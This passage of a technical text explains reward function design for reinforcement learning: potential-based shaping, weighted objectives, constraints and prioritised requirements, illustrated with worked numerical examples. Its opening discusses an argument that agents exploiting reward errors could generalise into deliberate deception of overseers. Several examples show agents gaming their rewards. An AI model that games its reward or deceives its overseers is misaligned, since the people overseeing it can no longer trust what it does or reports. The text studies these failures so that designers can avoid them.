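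The first half of Byrnes's argument fits the experimental record well. The merging cars and the sprinkler robot both show agents optimising what the reward function measures while neglecting what it was meant to measure. The second half is a forecast that small undetected violations will grow into a general policy of deception. Whether they do depends on how agents generalise. An agent could instead learn separate tricks for particular situations without developing a general motive to deceive.

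In the discussion of the scheming essay, one reader proposed starting with a trustworthy human overseer and using each aligned assistant to help supervise the next, so that oversight improves along with the agents. Byrnes accepted this as a valid counterargument and revised the section, though he doubts the approach for other reasons. Another objection is that a reward computed from the agent's thoughts will also have errors, which the agent could learn to exploit. Byrnes agrees that his pessimistic argument applies to at least some rewards of this type.

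A reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested searching for good reward functions in a simulation where many agents live together and a program tests candidate rewards. Byrnes replied that the search needs a space of candidates that includes at least some leading to AI that people would want around, and that nobody yet has the theory to define such a space. He agreed that the right settings within it would be very hard to predict without trial and error. But he said the simulation would differ from the real world in ways that matter, and that an AI might come out of it compassionate towards other AIs and indifferent to humans.

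## Adding guidance without changing the goal

Animal trainers also have to deal with sparse rewards. An animal that gets food for pressing a lever may take a long time to press it by accident, so the trainer first feeds the animal for approaching the lever. Psychologists call this *shaping*, and *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) describes reward shaping as the same idea applied to programs.

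The designer keeps the *base reward* R, which defines the task, and adds a second reward F for signs of progress. The agent trains on R + F, but the designer still judges its behaviour by R. Eric Wiewiora's encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* (2017) gives chess as an example of a task that needs this help, since the natural reward is a win or a loss.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. They report, in a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each circle,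 it earned a reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty for the rest.

Other progress bonuses can fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer agent that earns a reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is a rough guess at how good the state is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

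$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential works like height on a hillside. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses it for going down, so without discounting, if a walk ends where it began, its net reward from the potential is zero.

To see what happens with discounting, take a run of N steps through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Discounting each extra reward and adding them up gives

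$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})]$$

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later state. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends survive, so if G is the return from the base reward, the shaped return is

$$G' = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

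If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent has not yet acted in s₀, so every policy that starts there loses the same amount and their ranking does not change.

The argument also works from any later state, which gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. As Klassen notes, the identity holds for the values of any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the base reward and the shaped reward are an unhackable pair, because they rank all policies in the same order.

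### A four-cell example

Suppose a track has four cells, A, B, C and D, in a ring. The agent starts in A and moves forward one cell per step. From D it can continue to A or take an exit, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. Without shaping, the return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 if the agent exits at the first opportunity and 0 if it circles forever.

A naive designer might add 2 to the reward for each step that brings the agent closer to the exit. A more careful designer might instead assign potentials of 0, 2, 4 and 6 to cells A to D, and 0 to the exit.

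| Move | Base reward | Naive bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 |
| B to C | 0 | 2 | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 |
| C to D | 0 | 2 | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 |
| D to A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 |
| D to exit | 10 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 |

With the naive bonus, the agent collects 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 on its way to D, and leaving brings the total to 5.42 + 7.29 = 12.71. But if it circles, it collects 5.42 on every lap, and each lap starts four steps after the last:

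$$\frac{5.42}{1-0.9^4} \approx 15.76$$

So the agent does better by never leaving, like the bicycle.

With the potential, the extra rewards for one lap sum to 1.8 + 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.81 × 1.4 − 0.729 × 6 = 0. The extra rewards on the way to the exit also sum to 0. Leaving therefore returns 7.29 and circling returns 0, as they did without shaping. If the agent starts in B, whose potential is 2, shaping lowers both returns by 2, from 8.1 to 6.1 for leaving and from 0 to −2 for circling.

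The agent still gets guidance at every step. It earns a reward for each move towards D, and at D it gets 10 − 6 = 4 for leaving and −6 for starting another lap.

### Whether other forms are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of extra reward for transitions may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Multiplying the whole reward function by a positive constant is harmless but adds no guidance. The converse means only that no other form of shaping is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that some readers mistakenly take it to mean that all useful shaping must use a potential.

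In the ring, a naive bonus of 1 per step instead of 2 would do no harm, because leaving would return 10 and circling only 7.88. But if the exit reward were 5 instead of 10, leaving would return 6.36, and the same bonus would make circling the better choice. The designer has to calculate both returns to know whether the bonus is safe, which is seldom practical in a large task.

Researchers have looked for other safe forms mainly because *curiosity bonuses*, extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar states, do not naturally fit the potential-based form. Bahrpeyma describes several repairs by Forbes and colleagues. One method from 2024 adds the bonus and then subtracts all of it by the end of the episode. A 2025 method, ADOPS, uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the bonus so that it cannot make an action that is worse for the task more valuable than a better one. This guarantee assumes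 that the training algorithm eventually executes only stable policies. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, ADOPS kept the benefit of curiosity, whereas the earlier corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus.

### Where episodes end

Designers can easily forget to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, because an estimate of how good each state is will naturally be highest at the goal. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two exits. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a discount factor of γ, an agent in a neighbouring state with potential 0 gets a shaped reward of 1000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about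 0.1, and almost every project uses a higher discount factor.

The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) causes the trouble because the agent's actions determine which exit it reaches. Setting the extra reward for the last step to zero, as Grześ himself once proposed, is not enough, because the same imbalance can then arise one step earlier, between the states that lead to the exits.

An episode can also end because time runs out. Suppose the ring has no discounting, the exit gives a reward of 5 and the program stops each episode after 99 steps. An agent that circles will be in D when the episode stops, with 6 in extra rewards that no later step takes away. That is more than the 5 it would get by leaving. Grześ solves this by treating the potential of the state where the episode stops as zero, even if that state has a different potential when the agent passes through it. The last step into D then gives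 −4 instead of 2, and circling returns 0 again.

### Shaping as a first guess

For agents that keep a table of Q-values, shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to starting the table with a first guess at those values. Wiewiora (2003) compared two Q-learning agents in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. One starts with all its Q-values at zero and receives the shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with the Q-value of every action in a state s set to the potential Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that the same experience changes both tables by the same amounts.

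The step from B to C in the ring shows why. The shaped agent gets a reward of 1.6, and its initial values for B and C are both 0, so its error is 1.6 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.6. The other agent gets a reward of 0, but its initial values for B and C are 2 and 4, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6. Both agents then raise their value for B by the same fraction of 1.6.

The two tables differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The agents therefore behave identically if they choose actions by comparing their values, as nearly all standard methods do. Wiewiora suggests that designers who use a table of values should set its initial values and leave the reward function alone. This is harder to do with neural networks, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence still holds for neural networks.

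The result also explains why shaping can slow learning down. An agent whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal for the first time. If the initial values are optimistic and the environment has no randomness, the time is only polynomial. A bad potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make finding that policy take impractically long.

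The ideal potential is the *optimal value* of each state, meaning the return from acting as well as possible from there on. In the ring, those values are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. With them as potentials, the total reward is 0 for every correct move and −3.44 for going from D back to A. The agent can then choose correctly from the next reward alone. Laud calls the delay between an action and accurate knowledge of its value the *reward horizon*, and this kind of shaping cuts it to a single step.

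A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train the agent, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag because the remaining journey was shorter. Other researchers have derived potentials from demonstrations or temporal-logic formulas, and a method called HPRS builds one from a ranked list of requirements.

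### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential during training. In *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (2002), Laud and DeJong used the term *dynamic shaping* for extra rewards that change with experience, and tested them on a simulated two-legged walker. Some researchers believed an agent could not settle on a policy until its potential stopped changing.

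Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. The terms still cancel if the program uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

Suppose the potential of C rises from 4 to 5 while the agent is in C. The agent's reward for arriving used 4, so the amount subtracted when it leaves must also use 4. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated that the guarantee holds with random potentials that never settle. They also showed that Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because the agent's initial value estimates cannot include later changes to the potential.

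*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk et al., 2025) uses the agent's own current estimate of each state's value as the potential. This needs no outside knowledge, and the potential should get closer to the ideal one as the agent learns. But Bahrpeyma argues that the guarantee then applies only to an enlarged problem whose states include the agent's estimates, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task. Separate proofs establish convergence for agents that store their value estimates in tables.

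In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) get the potential from a small vision-language model, a program that processes both images and text. They give it pairs of images from training, along with a short description of the goal, and ask which image is closer to it. From the answers they train a scoring model r, and turn the score into a potential:

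$$\Phi(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal} \\ 0.9\,\sigma(r(s)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function σ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the potential never exceeds 0.9, so the total reward for the final step is always at least 0.1. The cap is unnecessary in theory, but Müller and Kudenko want the agent to have a clear incentive to finish. They had already found in a 2025 study that adding a constant to the potential changes how well shaping works with neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference.

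An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used a similar score directly as the reward, so errors by the vision-language model could change what the agent was learning to do. When the score is used only as a potential, errors should just slow learning. Müller and Kudenko report that their agents needed less experience to learn in two sets of simulated robot tasks, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen, and that the size of the improvement depended on how accurate the comparisons were.

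Their agent also stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, a common technique called *experience replay*. Whenever the potential changes, they recompute the extra rewards for all stored steps. Bahrpeyma explains that updating only the arrival term Φ(s′) would break the cancellation. Recomputing both terms avoids this, so at any moment the agent is working on a properly shaped problem. But that problem changes during training, and the theorem doesn't cover how well a neural network learns as it changes.

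Some recent work uses the formula without claiming the guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential for a language model that writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks them. The potential would rise along each correct stretch of a proof and drop sharply at the first error. The true values it would require aren't available, so the paper treats it only as a model of a good step-by-step reward.

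### When the designer's own reward is the wrong one to train on

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but an agent with limited abilities may never find that policy or be able to carry it out. For such an agent, a reward function with a different best policy can produce better results. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), call the search for this function the *optimal reward problem*:

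$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \lim_{N\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} R_O(s_t)\;\Big|\;R(\cdot\,;\theta)\right]$$

R_O is the designer's own reward, and R(· ; θ) is the reward function given to the agent, with adjustable numbers θ. The best θ leads the agent to earn the most R_O per step. This is the designer's problem as Lee and colleagues wrote it, except that the designer's reward replaces a score for behaviour.

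Their test case is a bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. After eating, the bird is at least five moves from the next worm, so a bird that plans three moves ahead expects zero reward from every action. A small extra reward for visiting places it has not been recently would give it a reason to leave the corridor.

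Sorg and colleagues' method adjusts θ while the bird forages. It estimates how a small change in each number in θ would affect the designer's reward, then changes the numbers in the direction that increases that reward. They proved that the method converges, usually to a local optimum. They also proved that a flexible enough reward function can make up for an arbitrarily poor model of the world.

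A reward function tuned in this way suits one particular agent. A bird that can plan seven moves ahead can already find the worm, and a reward for visiting new places might only distract it. Booth and colleagues likewise found that changing the learning algorithm changed their ranking of reward functions. A designer who upgrades the agent may therefore have to tune the reward again.

A potential can also help a planner that looks only a few moves ahead. When the bird adds up the shaped rewards for a three-move plan, the term γ³Φ(s₃) is left over, so the plan gets credit for ending in a promising state. This term can mislead an agent at the end of an episode, but it is useful here if the potential is a good estimate of future reward.

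### Shaping a wrong base reward

The proof of potential-based shaping holds whether or not the base reward is right. In the made-up boat race, circling returned 77.6 and finishing returned 60.5. If the designer adds a potential that rises towards the finish line and is 20 at the start, the returns become 57.6 and 40.5, and circling is still better by 17.1. The extra rewards may lead the boat to the finish line more often early in training, which could hide the fault for a while, but further training would still favour circling.

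Shaping can't supply a missing term either. If the reward for a car ignores passengers' comfort, no potential will change the ranking of smooth and rough driving. The designer has to change the base reward, for example by adding a penalty each time a runtime monitor (a program that watches the agent's behaviour) detects a broken rule. Such a penalty is meant to change which policy is best, so it needs a justification other than the shaping theorem.

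## Combining several goals into one number

A designer who adds a penalty for rough driving has to decide how much progress a smooth ride is worth. The usual method is a weighted sum, in which the designer writes a term for each goal, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R = w_1\,r_{\text{progress}} + w_2\,r_{\text{safety}} + w_3\,r_{\text{comfort}}$$

*SAW* (2026), a paper on training language models with several rewards at once, describes weights that stay fixed throughout training as standard practice.

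### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose a car earns 1 point for each metre of progress and loses 1,000 points for a collision. One collision then cancels out 1,000 metres of progress. If squeezing through a gap gains the car 15 metres and carries a 1% risk of collision, the expected result is 15 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 5 points, so the car does better by taking the gap. At a 2% risk, the expected result is −5 points, so it does better by waiting. Any pair of weights sets how many metres of progress offset a collision, even if the designer never thought about it.

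The best policy also depends on the units. Suppose the car gains one point per metre of progress and loses 1,000 points per collision, and even at its best it has one collision every 500 kilometres. Over that distance it gains 500,000 points and loses 1,000. If progress is then measured in kilometres and the weights stay the same, the car gains only 500 points and still loses 1,000, so the best policy is to stay parked.

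Designers therefore often rescale the terms before weighting them. *MOON-RL* (2026), a method for engineering design problems, uses simple hand-picked multipliers, such as 0.1 for one objective and 20 for another, based on each objective's range across a few workable designs. *PackFlow* (2026), which predicts the structure of molecular crystals, instead subtracts the average for a group of samples from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. But the standard deviation depends on what the policy currently does. If collisions per trip have a standard deviation of 2 early in training and 0.1 later, one extra collision lowers the scaled reward by 0.5 at first and by 10 later, so the trade-off between collisions and the other goals changes during training.

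The number of training runs needed to find good weights grows quickly as goals are added. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the marker rule alone, every weight produced an agent that obeyed it, and many of these agents also did well at the main task. With the lava rule added, only 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both rules and did well at the main task. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer grid might have found one, but each new rule already multiplies the number of training runs by seven.

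### GO4RES and the parking rover

In *GO4RES*, Chan, Zilberman and Cheng (2026) build the weighted sum from a diagram. They borrow from goal-oriented requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering in which developers split a broad goal into smaller ones until a sensor or other component can measure each one. The parent goal needs all of its subgoals in an AND split and at least one in an OR split.

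For each goal at the bottom of the tree, the designer writes a *utility function*, which turns a sensor reading into a number between 0 and 1. This common scale should stop measurements in large units from dominating the rest. The designer also gives each branch a weight, which is 1 by default. GO4RES builds the formula from the bottom up. At an AND split, it divides each weight by the total weight and adds up the weighted values. At an OR split, it multiplies each value by its weight and keeps the smallest or the largest, as the designer specifies. Training should make the result as small as possible, so where a high reading is good, the formula uses 1 minus the reading.

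Their example is a rover that learns to park. The weights of its four main goals add up to 5.5:

| Goal | Weight | Share of the cost | What the sensors measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park in an open spot | 1 | 1/5.5 | Angle to the markings, distance to the spot |
| Avoid collisions | 3 | 3/5.5 | Distance to objects, pressure on the bumper |
| Finish as soon as possible | 1 | 1/5.5 | Time since the start |
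| Find a spot with room for disabled parking | 0.5 | 0.5/5.5 | Number of vehicles near the spot |

Chan and colleagues call adjusting these weights "reward shaping", although it adds no extra reward of the kind described in the previous section. The weights are in the diagram, so a developer can change a priority without editing nested code and can trace each term of the formula back to a goal.

The rover measures its distance to objects with LiDAR, which uses laser light, and with radar. The LiDAR branch has a weight of only 0.3, which could reflect training in fog. If b is the bumper pressure and each d is a distance between 0 and 1, the collision part of the printed formula is

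$$\frac{3}{5.5}\left[\tfrac12 \min\big(0.3\,(1-d_{\text{LiDAR}}),\; 1\,(1-d_{\text{radar}})\big) + \tfrac12\, b\right]$$

Suppose fog hides an obstacle from the LiDAR, which reads 1, while the radar reads 0.1. The LiDAR's cost is 0.3 × 0 = 0, and the radar's is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Taking the minimum gives 0, so the less trusted sensor cancels the other's warning. Taking the maximum would give 0.9.

Even in clear weather, taking the minimum prioritizes the wrong sensor. If both sensors read 0.1, the costs are 0.27 for the LiDAR and 0.9 for the other sensor, so the formula uses 0.27. Lowering the LiDAR's weight to reflect less trust in it would make its cost even more likely to be the minimum. Taking the maximum would have a smaller drawback, since a false LiDAR echo could add up to 0.3 when nothing is there.

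The formula uses 1 minus each distance, so the smallest distance gives the largest cost. The mistake is easy to miss in the diagram because the label MIN is beside two goals about keeping a large distance, and the smaller of the two distances is the one that matters.

The clock term has a units problem. Chan and colleagues say that GO4RES normalises all utilities, but the printed term is the current time minus the start time. If the clock counts seconds, this term reaches 2/5.5 after two seconds, which is more than the whole collision branch can ever contribute. That branch can contribute at most 1.95/5.5, because the LiDAR's weight keeps the minimum at or below 0.3.

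A weight of 3 makes avoiding collisions the most important goal within a single step, but a collision can still lower the total cost of an episode if it saves enough time. A bump that lasts one step adds at most 0.27. If each further step before parking adds 0.1 and the episode ends when the rover has parked, a bump that saves three steps avoids 0.3.

Chan and colleagues describe the formula as the one used to train the rover, but they report no training run or result. Their other example is a formula that engineers used to evolve an antenna for a NASA mission. Chan and colleagues draw this formula as a goal tree, then convert the tree back into the same formula. This shows that a goal tree can represent an existing reward function, but it doesn't show that designers make fewer errors when they use one.

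### Training on goal trees

In *Iterative Environment Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Goal-Oriented Specification*, Schwan and Glesner trained agents on rewards built from goal trees. Each goal is a region of the state space, and the agent gets +1 for entering it and −1 for leaving it, so it gains nothing by going in and out. An AND split adds up the subgoals' rewards, with equal weights by default. The designer can also add a potential-based reward for getting closer to a goal.

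One of Schwan and Glesner's four tasks is to swing a pendulum upright and hold it still. When this was a single goal, 8 of 10 agents succeeded. They then split it into two subgoals, being upright and moving slowly. The goal at the top of the tree stayed the same, but half of the agents now learned to steady the pendulum without getting it upright. The weighted sum gives an agent part of the reward for meeting one subgoal, even though the AND split requires both.

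Rewarding the agents for getting closer to the upright position helped, but Schwan and Glesner resolved the conflict only by setting the weights by hand, to 0.8 for position and 0.2 for stability. A moon-landing task also needed hand-set weights, ranging from 20 to 200. In a third task, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, agents given an added reward for getting closer to the top consistently learned to stand still at the bottom. Schwan and Glesner's method makes it quicker to try another version of the reward, but the designer still has to train agents and inspect the results.

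### Ranked requirements

In *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), the designer sorts requirements into classes instead of giving them weights. Safety comes first, then a single target, then comfort. In the paper's main example, a car drives round a walled track. The safety requirement is never to hit a wall, and the target is to complete a lap. The five comfort requirements are to stay near the centre, keep above a minimum speed, keep below a maximum speed, steer gently and change the controls smoothly.

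Each requirement φ has a score r(φ, s) in state s. A safety requirement scores 1 if the state satisfies it and 0 if not. The other scores rise gradually from 0 at the worst possible violation to 1 when the state satisfies the requirement. HPRS combines the scores into

$$\Psi(s) = \sum_{\varphi}\Big(\prod_{\varphi' \prec \varphi} r(\varphi', s)\Big)\, r(\varphi, s)$$

The product covers all requirements in higher classes than φ. The safety score therefore multiplies the target score, and both multiply each comfort score. A car that is safe, halfway round and perfectly comfortable has Ψ = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. If it hits a wall, Ψ falls to 0 regardless of comfort.

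This sum doesn't always favour the higher class. Suppose the car advances from 0.5 to 0.6 of a lap and the total of its comfort scores drops from 5 to 3. Ψ falls from 4 to 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4, even though the car has moved closer to its target.

HPRS uses Ψ as a potential, so the agent receives R + Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) at each step. The base reward R is 1 when the car reaches the target and 0 otherwise, and a safety violation ends the episode. The shaping theorem guarantees that adding the potential terms does not change which policy is best for R. But R does not depend on comfort, so the theorem does not guarantee a comfortable ride.

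The proof also assumes no discounting, but *HPRS* lists a discount factor of 0.99 in its training settings for four tasks. With that factor, the formula as printed adds 0.01 × Ψ(s′) to the correct potential-based reward at each step. This small, lasting reward for comfort might explain some of the improvement in comfort in the experiments.

Berducci and colleagues compared HPRS with the reward experts had written for each of eight simulated tasks and with two weighted sums. One sum weighted every requirement equally, and the other used weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent stayed safe and reached the target.

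| Task | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | HPRS | Expert reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | 90 | 78 | 87 | 78 |
| Lunar lander | 91 | 91 | 91 | 72 |
| Two-legged walker | 40 | 43 | 96 | 99 |
| Same walker, rough ground | 3 | 3 | 85 | 29 |
| Driving a lap | 69 | 75 | 73 | 74 |
| Following another car | 73 | 81 | 99 | 97 |
| Four-legged robot | 73 | 7 | 90 | 96 |
| Humanoid robot | 0 | 0 | 74 | 99 |

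The decreasing weights express the intended priorities, but for the four-legged robot they did far worse than equal weights. The robot stayed safe in 94% of episodes but hardly ever reached its target. HPRS avoided such failures without tuning weights, although the expert reward was clearly better for the humanoid. Berducci and colleagues also used HPRS policies to drive physical one-tenth-scale cars.

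Ranking the classes does not resolve conflicts within a class. When Berducci and colleagues included the comfort requirements in the lap task, the car stayed below its maximum speed 99% of the time instead of 36%, and its controls became smoother. But it stayed above its minimum speed only 48% of the time instead of 89%. The designer also has to define the worst violation of each requirement. This determines how quickly the requirement's score falls, so it acts as another weight. Berducci and colleagues had good results with up to seven requirements, but say that handling large numbers of conflicting requirements remains an open problem. They cite an estimate that autonomous driving involves more than 200 rules.

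A simpler kind of ranking works for language models. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). The model learned to keep answers short much more easily than to get them right. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, which moved by at most 1.3 percentage points on AIME, a set of competition problems. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

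They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With their own training algorithm, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. This is worthwhile if correctness matters more than length. Lowering the weight on length also had a steadier effect on behaviour under the new rule.

Liu and colleagues also found that a common algorithm, GRPO, loses information when it adds rewards. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in total reward by the standard deviation of the totals. With two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 lead to the same update as totals of 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues instead standardise each reward before adding them, so that passing both checks counts for more than passing one.

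### Limits in place of weights

Designers often find it easier to say how much of something they will tolerate than to put a price on it. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent maximises its return from the main reward while keeping each of several costs within a limit:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \;\text{ for every } k$$

Roy and colleagues use costs that are 1 when the agent breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so each limit sets how often the agent may break that rule. For example, the designer can allow the agent to be in lava 1% of the time, without first running trials to find out what range of costs is normal.

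Training still uses a weighted sum, R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ and so on, but the program adjusts the weights itself. These weights are called *Lagrange multipliers*. After each round of training, the program compares the measured rate of violations with the limit:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\text{rate}_k - d_k)\big)$$

Suppose the agent may spend at most 1% of its time in lava but spends 5%, and the step size η is 10. The multiplier on the lava penalty then rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4. If the rate later falls to 0.5%, the multiplier drops by 0.05, and the main task counts for relatively more again.

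*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets the main reward to zero and expresses a robot's whole task as constraints, so the designer chooses no weights. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) turns only the safety requirements into constraints and keeps HPRS for the target and comfort requirements.

The multipliers can make training unstable. If the agent takes a long time to learn a required behaviour, the multiplier keeps growing and causes large updates. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier grows indefinitely. Roy and colleagues therefore make the multipliers and the main reward's weight add up to 1. With many constraints, this can leave almost no weight for the main task, so they add success at the task as another constraint. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) points out that a multiplier can drift even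 if it starts at its ideal value, because each round only partly optimises the policy. It proposes adjusting the multiplier with the kind of feedback controller that engineers use to hold a machine at a set level.

Constraints can also express goals that no fixed weights can. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. It should spend as much time as possible at the base while spending at least a third of its time at each site. An agent that tosses a coin at every step to choose between its two options achieves this.

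Suppose a step at the base earns 1 and a step at either site earns w. If w is greater than 1, the agent earns the most by going to one site and staying there. If w is less than 1, it earns the most by returning to the base after every visit, so it can spend at most a quarter of its time at each site if it divides its visits evenly. If w equals 1, every policy earns the same and the agent has nothing to learn from. Giving the two sites different weights makes the agent neglect one of them.

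With learned multipliers, the agent doesn't settle on the right policy here either. It neglects one site until that site's multiplier has risen enough to attract it, and then it neglects the other. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this switching by training a policy that takes the current multipliers as an input. They keep updating the multipliers after training, so the developer has to deploy the update rule along with the policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent meets every requirement in the long run and comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible average reward, where B is the largest possible gap between a reward and its required level.

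A limit on an average is a weak form of safety. An agent can meet a limit of one collision per thousand trips and still have a fatal collision on one of those trips. It may also exceed the limit during training, which matters if it trains on a real machine.

### Objectives joined by AND and OR

El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, keep a single number but replace the sum. The designer gives each objective a *fulfilment* between 0 and 1. To require several objectives at once, the designer joins them with an AND that takes their power mean:

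$$\mu_p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more influence to the least fulfilled objective.

| Progress and safety | Average (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p → 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Minimum (p → −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

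The average ranks the fast, dangerous car above the balanced one, while the other three means rank it below. The logic's AND allows only p ≤ 0, which excludes the average (p = 1). Its OR instead favours the objective closest to fulfilment. The designer can also give an objective lower priority by raising its lowest possible score. With an offset of 0.5, a fulfilment of x becomes (x + 0.5)/1.5, so a lander that wastes all its fuel still scores a third on fuel economy and can concentrate on landing first.

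El Mabsout and colleagues apply these operators to the agent's long-term value estimates, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, rather than to the reward at each step. The agent can therefore let one objective drop for a while if this improves the overall result later.

They also prove a lower bound on the least fulfilled objective. If the power mean of n objectives is y, then every objective is at least

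$$\big(n\,(y^{p} - 1) + 1\big)^{1/p}$$

The paper gives an example with two objectives, p = −2 and y = 0.9, and states a guaranteed minimum of 0.38. But its formula gives about 0.825 for these values, and 0.38 corresponds to y = 0.5.

In experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained this way reached a set score after 27,400 steps, compared with 66,600 for the best rival algorithm. Hopper's usual reward includes 1 point per step for staying up, and agents trained without the logic often collected about 1,000 points by standing still. The new formula requires every part of the leg to move forward, so it gave standing still a fulfilment of almost zero. But it also drops the point for staying up, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the sum.

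The method depends on how the designer converts each objective to the scale from 0 to 1, and El Mabsout and colleagues warn that a poor conversion distorts the priorities. They also square some fulfilments to emphasise the main task, which has much the same effect as a weight. When errors in the agent's value estimates make an objective look more fulfilled than it is, the agent gives it too little attention. They reduced these errors by 77% on Hopper by adding a training term, but this adds another setting to choose. Their agents learned faster than those of rival methods but reached lower final performance.

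## MoVEMo: reward functions as verified state machines

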